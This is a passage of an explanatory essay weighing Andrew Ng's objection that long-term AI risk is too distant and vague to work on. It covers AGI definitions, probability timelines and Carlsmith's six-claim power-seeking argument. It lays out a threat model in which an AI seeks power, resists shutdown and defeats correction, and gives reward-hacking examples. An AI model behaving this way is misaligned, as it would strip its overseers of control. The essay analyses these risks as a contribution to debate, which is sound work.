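# Are the long-term risks of advanced AI too vague to take seriously? How uncertainty about timelines bears on the objection

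## The objection, and the terms needed to judge it

The long-term risks of advanced AI are the large-scale harms that could follow from AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. The most extreme is human extinction, which could happen if people lose control of such systems or if someone uses one as a weapon. In the mid-2010s Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned the public about these risks, and some researchers building AI answered that such systems were too far off to reason about. The usual reply is that AI has advanced quickly since then, and that even a moderate chance of human-level AI within a few years should change what people do today.

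Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, gave the objection its best-known form in February 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that centuries from now people may have settled Mars and pollution there may be killing them, but that it is not productive to work on that yet. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, and that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that."

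Ng told the interviewer that he thought human-level AI was far away because it would take significantly different algorithms. He cited machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese systems had trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. In a written answer, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" and that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and is limited by their supply.

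Fortune (2016) reported that Ng told a conference in March 2016 that he had no objection to committees that study killer robots but did not want to sit on one. His remark about productive work is also narrower than it first looks. A commenter on the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") pointed out that not knowing how to work on a problem productively doesn't show that nobody should work on it. Early work on a hard problem is often unproductive, but someone may still have to do it.

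### The argument in three steps

Put in order, the objection runs like this:

1. The AI that could do such harm is distant.
2. What is distant can be described only vaguely.
3. What is vague should not claim effort now.

Ng never laid the argument out this way. His Mars passage is about distance and wasted effort, and he described the trouble on Mars concretely, with pollution and people dying. The middle step connects distance to wasted effort. Distance makes work pointless when nobody can yet describe what to plan for, because an engineer cannot build a safeguard for a machine whose workings are unknown. Distance alone does not make work pointless. Governments design nuclear waste stores to last thousands of years, because engineers can predict fairly well how the waste will behave.

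Ng later made vagueness his main objection. In an October 2023 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he described seeking out people who feared that AI could cause human extinction and asking them how it could happen. They told him that a bad actor could use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI could wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they came down to "it could happen". He said he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth will not lead aliens here to destroy us. He did not mention Mars or centuries in the letter. He also described harms from taking the fear seriously: school students had grown apprehensive about AI and did not want to be part of it, and there were proposals to license large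 models, which he thought would hold back open-source developers.

Ng's estimate of how long AGI will take has also shortened. By February 2026, he was speaking of "many decades" where he had once spoken of hundreds or thousands of years, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He has not softened his view of the warnings. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported in September that Ng also regards them as a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation.

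### How many people argue this way

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers better evidence of how common an argument is than one prominent critic does. It maps the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many of the best-known people in AI. The 2025 version covered 463 transcripts. A September 2026 revision extended the corpus to episode 493 and extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of the 209 that concerned existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

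Language models did most of the sorting. In the 2025 version, GPT-4.1 split each transcript by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarized the same passages, and GPT-4.1 compared and merged their summaries. The models extracted "reasoning chains" from the merged summaries. A chain is a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including any necessary premise the speaker left unsaid. The researchers paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point where they conflicted. For the revision, they also grouped chains that reach their conclusion by the same reasoning, and counted the chains and speakers in each group.

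Two of the groups matter here, and each contains two chains from two speakers. The researchers label the first "Distant timeline reduces AI risk urgency". Its premise is that human-level AI needs major breakthroughs and is either far off or highly uncertain in its timing. If the risk is centuries away, the speakers argue, present actions will probably not affect it and later generations will be better placed to act, so more immediate threats should come first. The second group is "AI doom claims are epistemically invalid speculation". Its speakers argue that doom scenarios depend on unknown mechanisms and cannot be falsified. They also argue that a valid probability needs past cases and a known mechanism, so nobody can put a probability on AI doom.

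Each of those groups makes up only about 2% of the 101 chains on the optimistic side of the existential-risk catalogue. The claim that AI is distant appears more often on its own. Ten speakers argued that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, and concluded that catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible. Five others ranked AI below threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, partly because they saw AI takeover as speculative or distant.

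The catalogue also separates two objections that the three-step argument combines. In the distant-timeline chains, the conclusion that acting now is futile follows directly from AI being far off, without any claim about vagueness. The speculation chains are about the quality of the claim and would apply equally to AI due next year. So a critic can hold either view without the other, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

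These counts may not generalise far, because podcast guests are a selected group. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. A group of two could also easily become three or four if the models drew its boundary differently. Some of the other figures changed a great deal between versions. Truong and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements about existential risk to a clash over definitions in 2025, but 4% in the revision. The study therefore doesn't settle how much of the dispute is about words, which is a reason to define the main terms before going further.

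### Human-level AI and transformative AI

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Writers define it differently. In a 2026 interview, Ng defined it strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis, and complained that some businesses have pushed looser definitions. In a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he called AGI a term of hype and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to settle whether anyone has built it.

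High-level machine intelligence is a looser term than AGI, requiring only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The choice of definition affects when people expect AGI to arrive. A system could do most professions competently and still fail at some task that any human can learn, so two people using different definitions could agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

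Transformative AI is a term for the effect on the world, whatever the machine's resemblance to a person. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and meant AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed version that a system can meet in any of these ways:

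- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the driver of such a change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky called even this definition "far from precise", but it allows for transformative AI to arrive before human-level AI, or without it. For example, a system that enormously sped up a few important sciences but could not drive a truck might qualify.

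Readers tend to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative" is meant to convey. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, found that most people took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business, which is usually a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars. He also distinguished between when a technology arrives and when its effects occur. By 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been almost certain, though most of it had yet to happen. AI could likewise make a great change almost certain decades before people feel its full effects.

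### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People often give it as a single year, which leaves out most of what they believe. A fuller form is a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among the possible dates and "never". The figures below are invented.

| By the end of | Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Chance added since the row above |
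|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% | 10% |
| 2038 | 50% | 30% |
| 2060 | 75% | 25% |
| 2090 | 90% | 15% |
| Later or never | – | 10% |

Each figure in the middle column is an arrival probability, the chance that the stated level of AI exists by the stated date. This probability cannot fall as the dates get later. The right-hand column gives the chances of arrival within each period, which add up to 100%.

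The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, which here is 2038. Someone who holds this distribution thinks AI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2038 as it is to arrive later or never. They don't necessarily expect it in 2038 itself, and they might not be surprised to see it in 2030. Forecasters tend to report medians because they can't calculate an average arrival date when one possible outcome is "never".

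The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% of the probability and the latest 10%. In the table it runs from 2028, ten years before the median, to 2090, 52 years after it. Intervals are naturally lopsided like this when something might come soon but might also run into unforeseen obstacles. If someone gave "never" a 15% chance, their interval would have no upper end, because the chance of arrival would not reach 90% by any date.

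A median can mislead without its interval. Suppose a second forecaster is nearly sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2036 and 2040. Her median is also 2038, but she sees almost no chance of arrival by 2031, compared with one in five in the table. The two forecasts therefore have very different implications for what to have ready by 2031.

A coarser version of the table is enough for calculation. This working distribution gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a further 30% by 2038, and 50% later or never. The 20% is a "moderate probability", which here means a chance of arrival between roughly 10% and 50%. Such a chance is too large to ignore but too small to justify planning only for arrival by that date.

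Ng's "maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know" is too loose to give a probability distribution. He could have given human-level AI a 5% chance within twenty years or a one-in-a-million chance, and those beliefs would call for very different responses. Karnofsky, who quoted the passage in 2016, thought Ng might well be right about certain forms of advanced AI but had found no systematic argument for such late dates. His own estimate was an arrival probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within twenty years.

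### Which step each reply attacks

One reply to the objection is that recent progress undermines the claim that the AI in question is distant. If systems have gained abilities much faster than the critics expected, they should shift some probability from later arrival dates to earlier ones. The size of the shift depends on which abilities count and how much of the progress needed to build such AI they represent.

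Threat models address the claim that distant AI can be described only vaguely. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, with the conditions each step needs. If someone can write a good one for a system that does not exist yet, the risk can be described even though it is distant. Threat models also address Ng's 2023 complaint. Progress in AI does not answer that complaint by itself, because a critic may accept that human-level AI is near and still find the stories about extinction empty.

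Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is relevant to the claim that vague risks do not deserve effort now. People buy insurance against events whose timing they cannot predict, and they pay for research into dangers they do not understand, because the cost is small compared with the possible loss. Whether AI risk is similar depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how much money and effort a precaution would take, and whether any precaution would help. Ng's remark that he would not know what to work on concerns the last of these.

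## Sorting out what "vague" means

A claim is vague when nobody can say what would make it true. It is uncertain when its meaning is clear but nobody knows whether it is true. A claim can be uncertain without being vague, like "This coin will land heads," or vague but almost certainly true, like "Something bad will happen eventually." When critics call AI risk vague, they may mean any of five things, and each calls for a different answer.

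| Complaint | Test | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| The key terms have no sharp boundary | Would the decision change if the boundary moved within reason? | Name the threshold that matters to the decision |
| Nobody gives a mechanism | Can a critic point to the particular step they reject? | Write out the steps and the conditions each one needs |
| Nobody can assign a probability | Could two people who disagree write a bet that a third could settle? | Word the claim so that a judge could apply it, then estimate |
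| No observation would count against the claim | Can its supporters name in advance a finding that would lower their confidence? | Predict earlier, observable steps, with dates |
| Nobody knows a useful action | Can anyone describe a task to start now, and how it would reduce the harm? | Make a specific proposal |

Each test applies to a particular statement of the risk, so one person's version can pass where another's fails.

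### Terms with blurred edges

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that the term AGI has stopped being useful. She collected definitions that sound alike but differ widely. One of OpenAI's definitions is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI as efficient learning of new skills. An older definition requires a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. AI's abilities are "jagged", far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so AI could meet these definitions years apart. If it had improved evenly, one system might have met them all at about the same time.

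In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from spring 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defends the term "AGI" by comparing AGI to a cloud that hikers see from far below. They talk about how it would feel to be inside the cloud or above it. After hours of climbing, they notice a faint haze and can't tell whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, and later it thins. No moment marks the edge, but at some point they are in the cloud, and afterwards they are above it. The idea of the cloud also helps them prepare, by roping themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility and taking cameras for the view from the top.

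In this comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord argues that a blurred concept works well for planning from a distance but badly near its boundary. He sets his own bar for AGI somewhat above today's systems, but accepts that it is "already debatable whether we're in the cloud". On his account, the term AGI becomes vaguer as we approach it, whereas the objection to AI risk assumes that distance makes things vague.

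Toner also calls AGI a fuzzy cloud and thinks current systems are inside it. She is more critical of the term, and says it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI was not.

Ord's comparison slightly understates how unclear the term is. Hikers agree on what a cloud is and differ only over where it starts. People who define AGI by economic output, speed of learning or inner life have different properties in mind, and a system could have one without the others. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart trace the competing definitions to incompatible values and assumptions. Much of the problem is therefore ambiguity, which speakers can remove by saying which meaning they intend.

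"AGI" is not the only vague term. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. They propose keeping "existential" for human extinction.

#### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a Comment in Nature that current language models already are AGI. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They granted that any exact threshold is arbitrary and reasoned from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators,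 which don't.

Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence in their argument. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The four judged that leading models met the lower two tiers, and that requiring the third would rule out nearly every human. They also argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike design.

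Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this redefines the term. They wrote that AGI originally meant robust competence across unfamiliar situations, which high scores on well-known tests don't establish. Some of their evidence may already be out of date. They played down AI's mathematical results as isolated problems solved by recombining known techniques. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that by September OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The company said that one of its models had produced the proof and another had formalized and verified it, but outside experts had not yet examined it. Such a result would weaken their case about AI's ability, but not their objection to the definition.

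Philosophers found a different weakness in the Comment. Daniel Story, commenting under the Daily Nous report, noted that it defines AGI by what humans can do, yet calls it human-centred bias to require control of a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer to the Comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Part of this dispute is factual, such as how well models cope with unfamiliar problems, but the rest would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

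The argument intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observed that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. When a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, while the researcher Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less data.

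Even "can do the task" is vague when capability is measured, because the answer depends on the success rate required. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 Astra can complete unaided falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes if the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Anyone who wants a definite standard has to choose that rate as well as the tasks. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made such a choice when they listed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

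#### What a blurred term costs, and how to fix it

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how a vague term can become expensive as the event it describes approaches. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, and its charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. Willison (2026) traces the later changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a licence through 2032, regardless of what OpenAI has built by then.

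The profit figure could be audited, but it had little to do with intelligence. The calendar date has nothing to do with intelligence, but the companies could use it because they needed to know when their obligations ended. People planning for AI risk need to know other things, such as when a system could do serious harm.

Some people treat disagreement about what AGI means as a sign that it is close. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a forum post from January 2025, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Travelers who are far away agree on which direction to go, and they argue about whether they meant Brooklyn or Broadway only when they arrive. The comparison explains why disputes might grow as AGI approaches, but such disputes are poor evidence of when it will arrive, because commercial interest can also start them. Toner also distinguishes conceptual distance from distance in time.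 Superintelligence is far from today's systems as an idea, but nobody knows how many years away it is.

Whether a vague boundary matters depends on the decision. Ord's hikers should rope up whether the cloud "starts" where visibility falls to fifty metres or to ten. A government deciding whether to fund research on controlling AI could reach the same answer under several definitions of AGI. But a law that took effect "when AGI exists" would need a precise definition, since by some definitions it would already be in force.

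Ord and Toner both recommend reducing the vagueness by naming the change that matters. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Toner's include AI that fully automates AI research and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Any of these is a better basis for a plan than AGI. They are still somewhat imprecise, and Ord's three could arrive years apart, so a planner has to pick one. Toner also lists AI becoming conscious, a specific milestone that nobody knows how to detect.

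*The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* warns that people who never hear of a new technical definition will still understand the word in the old way. If a company announces that it has met its own narrow standard for AGI, the public will think it has achieved something much larger. A plain description of what the system can do avoids this problem.

### Mechanism, probability, disproof and action

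Ng complained in 2023 that nobody could tell him how AI would cause extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar complaint in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, calling the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She also did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

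Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that she was rejecting:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. Staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged and gaining resources would help the system reach almost any goal, so it is likely to seek them.
3. If the system can improve itself, its abilities may quickly pass those of people.
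4. When people notice the problem and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it resists.
5. By then it is capable enough to defeat their attempts.

In her remark about values, Mitchell denies the first step. She thinks a system so intelligent would care about the right things. Because she can identify the step she rejects, the argument passes the test for a mechanism, however improbable it may be. "Speculative" here means unproven, and evidence about that step would help. The people Ng questioned may have done worse, because if they told him only that "it could happen", they gave him no step to reject.

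The complaint about probability appears in the comments on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, where one commenter compared AGI to the Second Coming and argued that both hypotheses are too underspecified for any probability to be valid. Someone replied that people in every subject use the same words for different things to some degree. The first commenter is right about a sentence like "AGI will be dangerous", since nobody could settle a bet on it. But forecasters can ask narrower questions. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Judges might disagree about whether AI had reached 97% or 99%, but they could tell whether it was near that mark or far below it.

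The answer to a clearly defined question can still be worthless. The podcast guests who said that a valid probability needs past cases and a known mechanism were making this separate point about how far to trust the estimates, so better wording will not satisfy them.

Ng's comparison with hostile aliens is an example of the complaint that claims about AI risk can't be disproved. The complaint is right about "AI could cause human extinction", since no observation could rule that out. The steps in the argument above are easier to test. One is that capable systems tend to resist shutdown whenever it would stop them from reaching a goal, and experimenters can look for that behaviour. If they look hard in increasingly capable systems and rarely find it, people who believe the argument should become less confident. The systems could be hiding it, but anyone who counts both resistance and its absence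 as support has made the claim immune to evidence, and then the complaint is fair. It is equally fair against someone who says that AI is under control and can't name a result that would change their mind.

The last complaint is Ng's original one, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Ord's experience partly answers it. About ten years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, not long after Ng's Mars remark, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and did not know what the phrase meant. Forethought says that the field now has hundreds of practitioners and that many governments want their help. Ord lists other slow work that people could begin early, including foundational research and training students.

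These examples show that people could describe tasks and start on them long before the AI in question existed. It is harder to say whether the work has made anyone safer. Ord measures the size of the field and the demand for its members, but a field can grow without reducing the danger it studies. Critics are wrong to say that there is nothing to do, but they have a stronger case when they say that nobody has shown that the work helps.

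### Does distance make a danger vague?

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid 500 metres across and calculate that its path will meet the Earth's in 150 years. That is further off than most estimates for advanced AI, yet the danger passes every test in the table. Everyone knows what counts as an impact and how it does damage. Astronomers can use the uncertainty in the orbit to calculate a probability of collision, and each new sighting can raise that probability or rule the collision out. Engineers can work on ways to deflect the asteroid.

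Suppose a government warns of a raised threat of attack this weekend but names no place, method or attacker. The warning fails most of the tests, even though the danger is days away. The September announcements about AGI have the same defect. Brockman and Huang were talking about the present, but their claims were as indefinite as anything said about the 2040s.

Distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a danger vague. A critic can still make the narrower claim that an asteroid follows known laws, while future AI depends on inventions and choices that nobody has made yet. Ord offers some support for this claim, noting that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they are based on, existed nine years before he was writing. An engineer in early 2017 could not have described in any detail the systems that people now worry about.

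Those systems were hard to describe because people did not know how they would be designed, and that ignorance does not decrease steadily over time. It can drop suddenly with one invention, or persist until shortly before a system is built. Some of the argument about misalignment also never depended on the design. For instance, the difficulty of specifying a goal applies to any system that pursues one. If advanced AI is far off, that is a reason to expect missing detail about the machine, but a critic still has to show that the missing detail matters to the risk.

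### Vagueness in the eye of the observer

Some of the vagueness may come from the person imagining the risk. Construal level theory, an influential idea in social psychology, holds that people picture things more abstractly when they are further away in time or space, less likely, or about people less like themselves. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory with the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. If the theory is right, a danger thirty years away could seem vague even to someone who has read a detailed account of it.

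In the best-known experiment on distance in time, published in 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The gap between the groups was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

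The effect almost disappeared when 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions repeated the work. In the part on time, Calderon and colleagues tested 2,941 participants and found a gap of 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from just above zero to 0.16. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. Neither distance in space nor likelihood made a detectable difference. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect until the researchers adjusted for how much more flattering the abstract descriptions sounded.

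Other checks had similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. An earlier review of the published experiments had found a medium-sized effect of distance, but when other researchers reanalysed the same data and corrected for publication bias, the direct effect on abstraction was near zero.

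Defenders of the theory responded in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They say that the 78-laboratory project included many inattentive participants and people working in a second language, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that some of its ways of creating distance were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis and a new experiment both show an effect of time. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the design and measurement, and argues against treating the result as a simple pass or fail for the theory.

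The criticism about attention matters less than it might seem. About a fifth of the participants in the time experiment failed a question about their instructions. Excluding them barely changed the estimate, although its margin of error then just included zero. People may well think a little more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow, but the large effect that made the theory famous has not replicated, so it doesn't justify explaining away critics of AI risk.

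Even the original result would have little bearing on AI. The experiment compared tomorrow with next year, so it did not test decades, and it recorded which description people preferred, not how much detail they could have given if asked. Someone can have a hazy picture of a risk because no good account exists or because they have not read one. The feeling of vagueness is therefore weak evidence about the risk, and asking for an account and examining it would reveal more. Ng did ask, and his complaint is about the answers he got, which a theory about how people imagine the future cannot refute.

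### What a nearer date would cure

A shorter timeline could help most with the complaint that there is nothing useful to do. If the dangerous systems will resemble current ones, researchers can study current systems and expect some results to carry over. Ng could see no such connection in 2015. But this benefit depends on the resemblance. If human-level AI arrived in three years through a design nobody has yet thought of, engineers would be no better able to prepare for it than Ng was. A near date also rules out some slow projects, such as books, which Ord estimates take about five years to have a real effect.

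Giving a date partly answers the complaint that the forecasts can't be disproved. A forecast for 2031 can be checked within five years, while a forecast of "some day" can never be proved wrong. But the date tests only the claim about arrival. Human-level AI could arrive on schedule and do no great harm, or arrive late and still do the harm predicted. A near date also helps little if the forecast is loosely worded. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. People will still be able to argue at the end of 2027 about whether it came.

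With probabilities, too, short-range predictions help only in estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters who make them soon find out how well they did and can adjust, but they learn much less about the chance that human-level AI, once built, would cause a catastrophe, which is the number the critics doubt most.

Moving the predicted date of extinction from 2060 to 2030 does not help explain how it would happen, so a shorter timeline does not meet the demand for a mechanism. Experiments on real systems can provide part of the missing explanation, whether or not anyone has revised a forecast.

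Vague terms cause more disagreement as the things they describe get closer. The term "AGI" worked well enough when every definition of it lay far in the future, but people looking at the same machine now disagree about whether it qualifies. Ord's hikers will agree again once they are well above the cloud, but that is too late for anyone who needed to know when to rope up. Before setting out, they could have agreed on how many metres of visibility would count as being in the cloud.

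## Restating the risk as claims that can be checked

When Ng asked how AI could cause human extinction, a useful answer would have given him separate steps that he could accept or reject. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives such steps. It restates the fear of losing control of AI as six claims about the years up to 2070, with a probability for each. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

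The argument is about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be harmless, as when a chess program learns to lose. Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such systems need not be human-level AI. Carlsmith expects them to have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any aim.

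The table lists shortened versions of his six claims. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true, so multiplying down the column gives the chance that all six claims are true. The last column repeats the calculation with the timing figure raised to 95%.

| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Running total | Running total with timing at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
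| **Timing:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 95% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 76% |
| **Difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% |
| **Damage:** some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 20% |
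| **Disempowerment:** the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.5% |

Carlsmith rounded his total to 5%, then added a note in May 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He considered all these numbers rough. His lowest and highest figures for each claim gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

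### Where a critic can disagree

The incentives claim would fail if planning systems turned out not to be very useful. For example, companies might get most of their work done with collections of specialized tools, none of which makes plans. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini cite Eric Drexler as thinking that people can and should build advanced AI without goals.

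Much of the technical dispute is about the difficulty claim. Engineers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, but the reward can fail to match what they wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles that kept earning them. Another system learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, picking up shields to protect itself. It kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. Its reward was sound, but it had learned a habit that was useful only in its training conditions.

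Carlsmith still gave the difficulty claim only a 40% probability because, besides errors like these, it requires a system to look good enough to use and then seek power in a situation it actually encounters. He expected ordinary testing to expose many such systems, and thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The philosophers Müller and Cannon make a more careful version of this argument, that an intelligence general enough to threaten humanity could reflect on its own goals and would seek ethical coherence instead of keeping whatever goal it started with. Bales and colleagues answer that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals in this way.

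The damage claim sets a threshold of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so someone could check whether it had been met. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt was that he expected smaller failures first and thought people might respond to them. He put the probability at 65% because many developers would be competing and the less responsible ones might go ahead anyway. He gave the disempowerment claim a lower probability because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the loss of all human control.

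Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" more broadly than Swoboda and colleagues recommend. He follows Ord in counting anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so people could survive one. Whether a permanent loss of power would be that bad is partly a question of values, so observation alone cannot settle it. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good future might put the probability well below 95%.

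Carlsmith admits that his claims are not precise enough for a prediction market, but a reader who finds his overall estimate too high can say which figure is wrong.

### What a nearer date changes

Suppose recent progress convinces someone that APS systems are almost sure to be feasible by 2070, and they raise the timing figure from 65% to 95%. If they change nothing else, the total rises from about 5% to about 7.5%. Even certainty about timing would raise it only to 7.9%, the product of the other five figures. Raising the difficulty figure from 40% to 80% while keeping the timing figure at 65% would double the total to 10.3%.

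A nearer date therefore matters most to a critic whose only objection was that the risk was far off. Someone who doubts that misaligned systems could defeat every attempt to stop them can accept the nearer date and barely change their estimate. Timing alone cannot explain Carlsmith's revision. Certainty about timing would raise his original total to just under 10%, even including the percentage point or two he would have added for routes outside his six claims.

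The other figures may also depend partly on the date. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and arrival in ten years would leave researchers much less time. An early arrival would also leave more years before 2070 for the damage to occur and spread. If a near date justified raising the difficulty figure to 50% as well, the total would be 9.4%. But raising it would require a separate argument about how fast alignment research moves, which a chart of AI's growing abilities does not provide. A near date could also lower the difficulty figure, if the dangerous systems turn out to resemble current ones.

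### Too many steps, or too good a story

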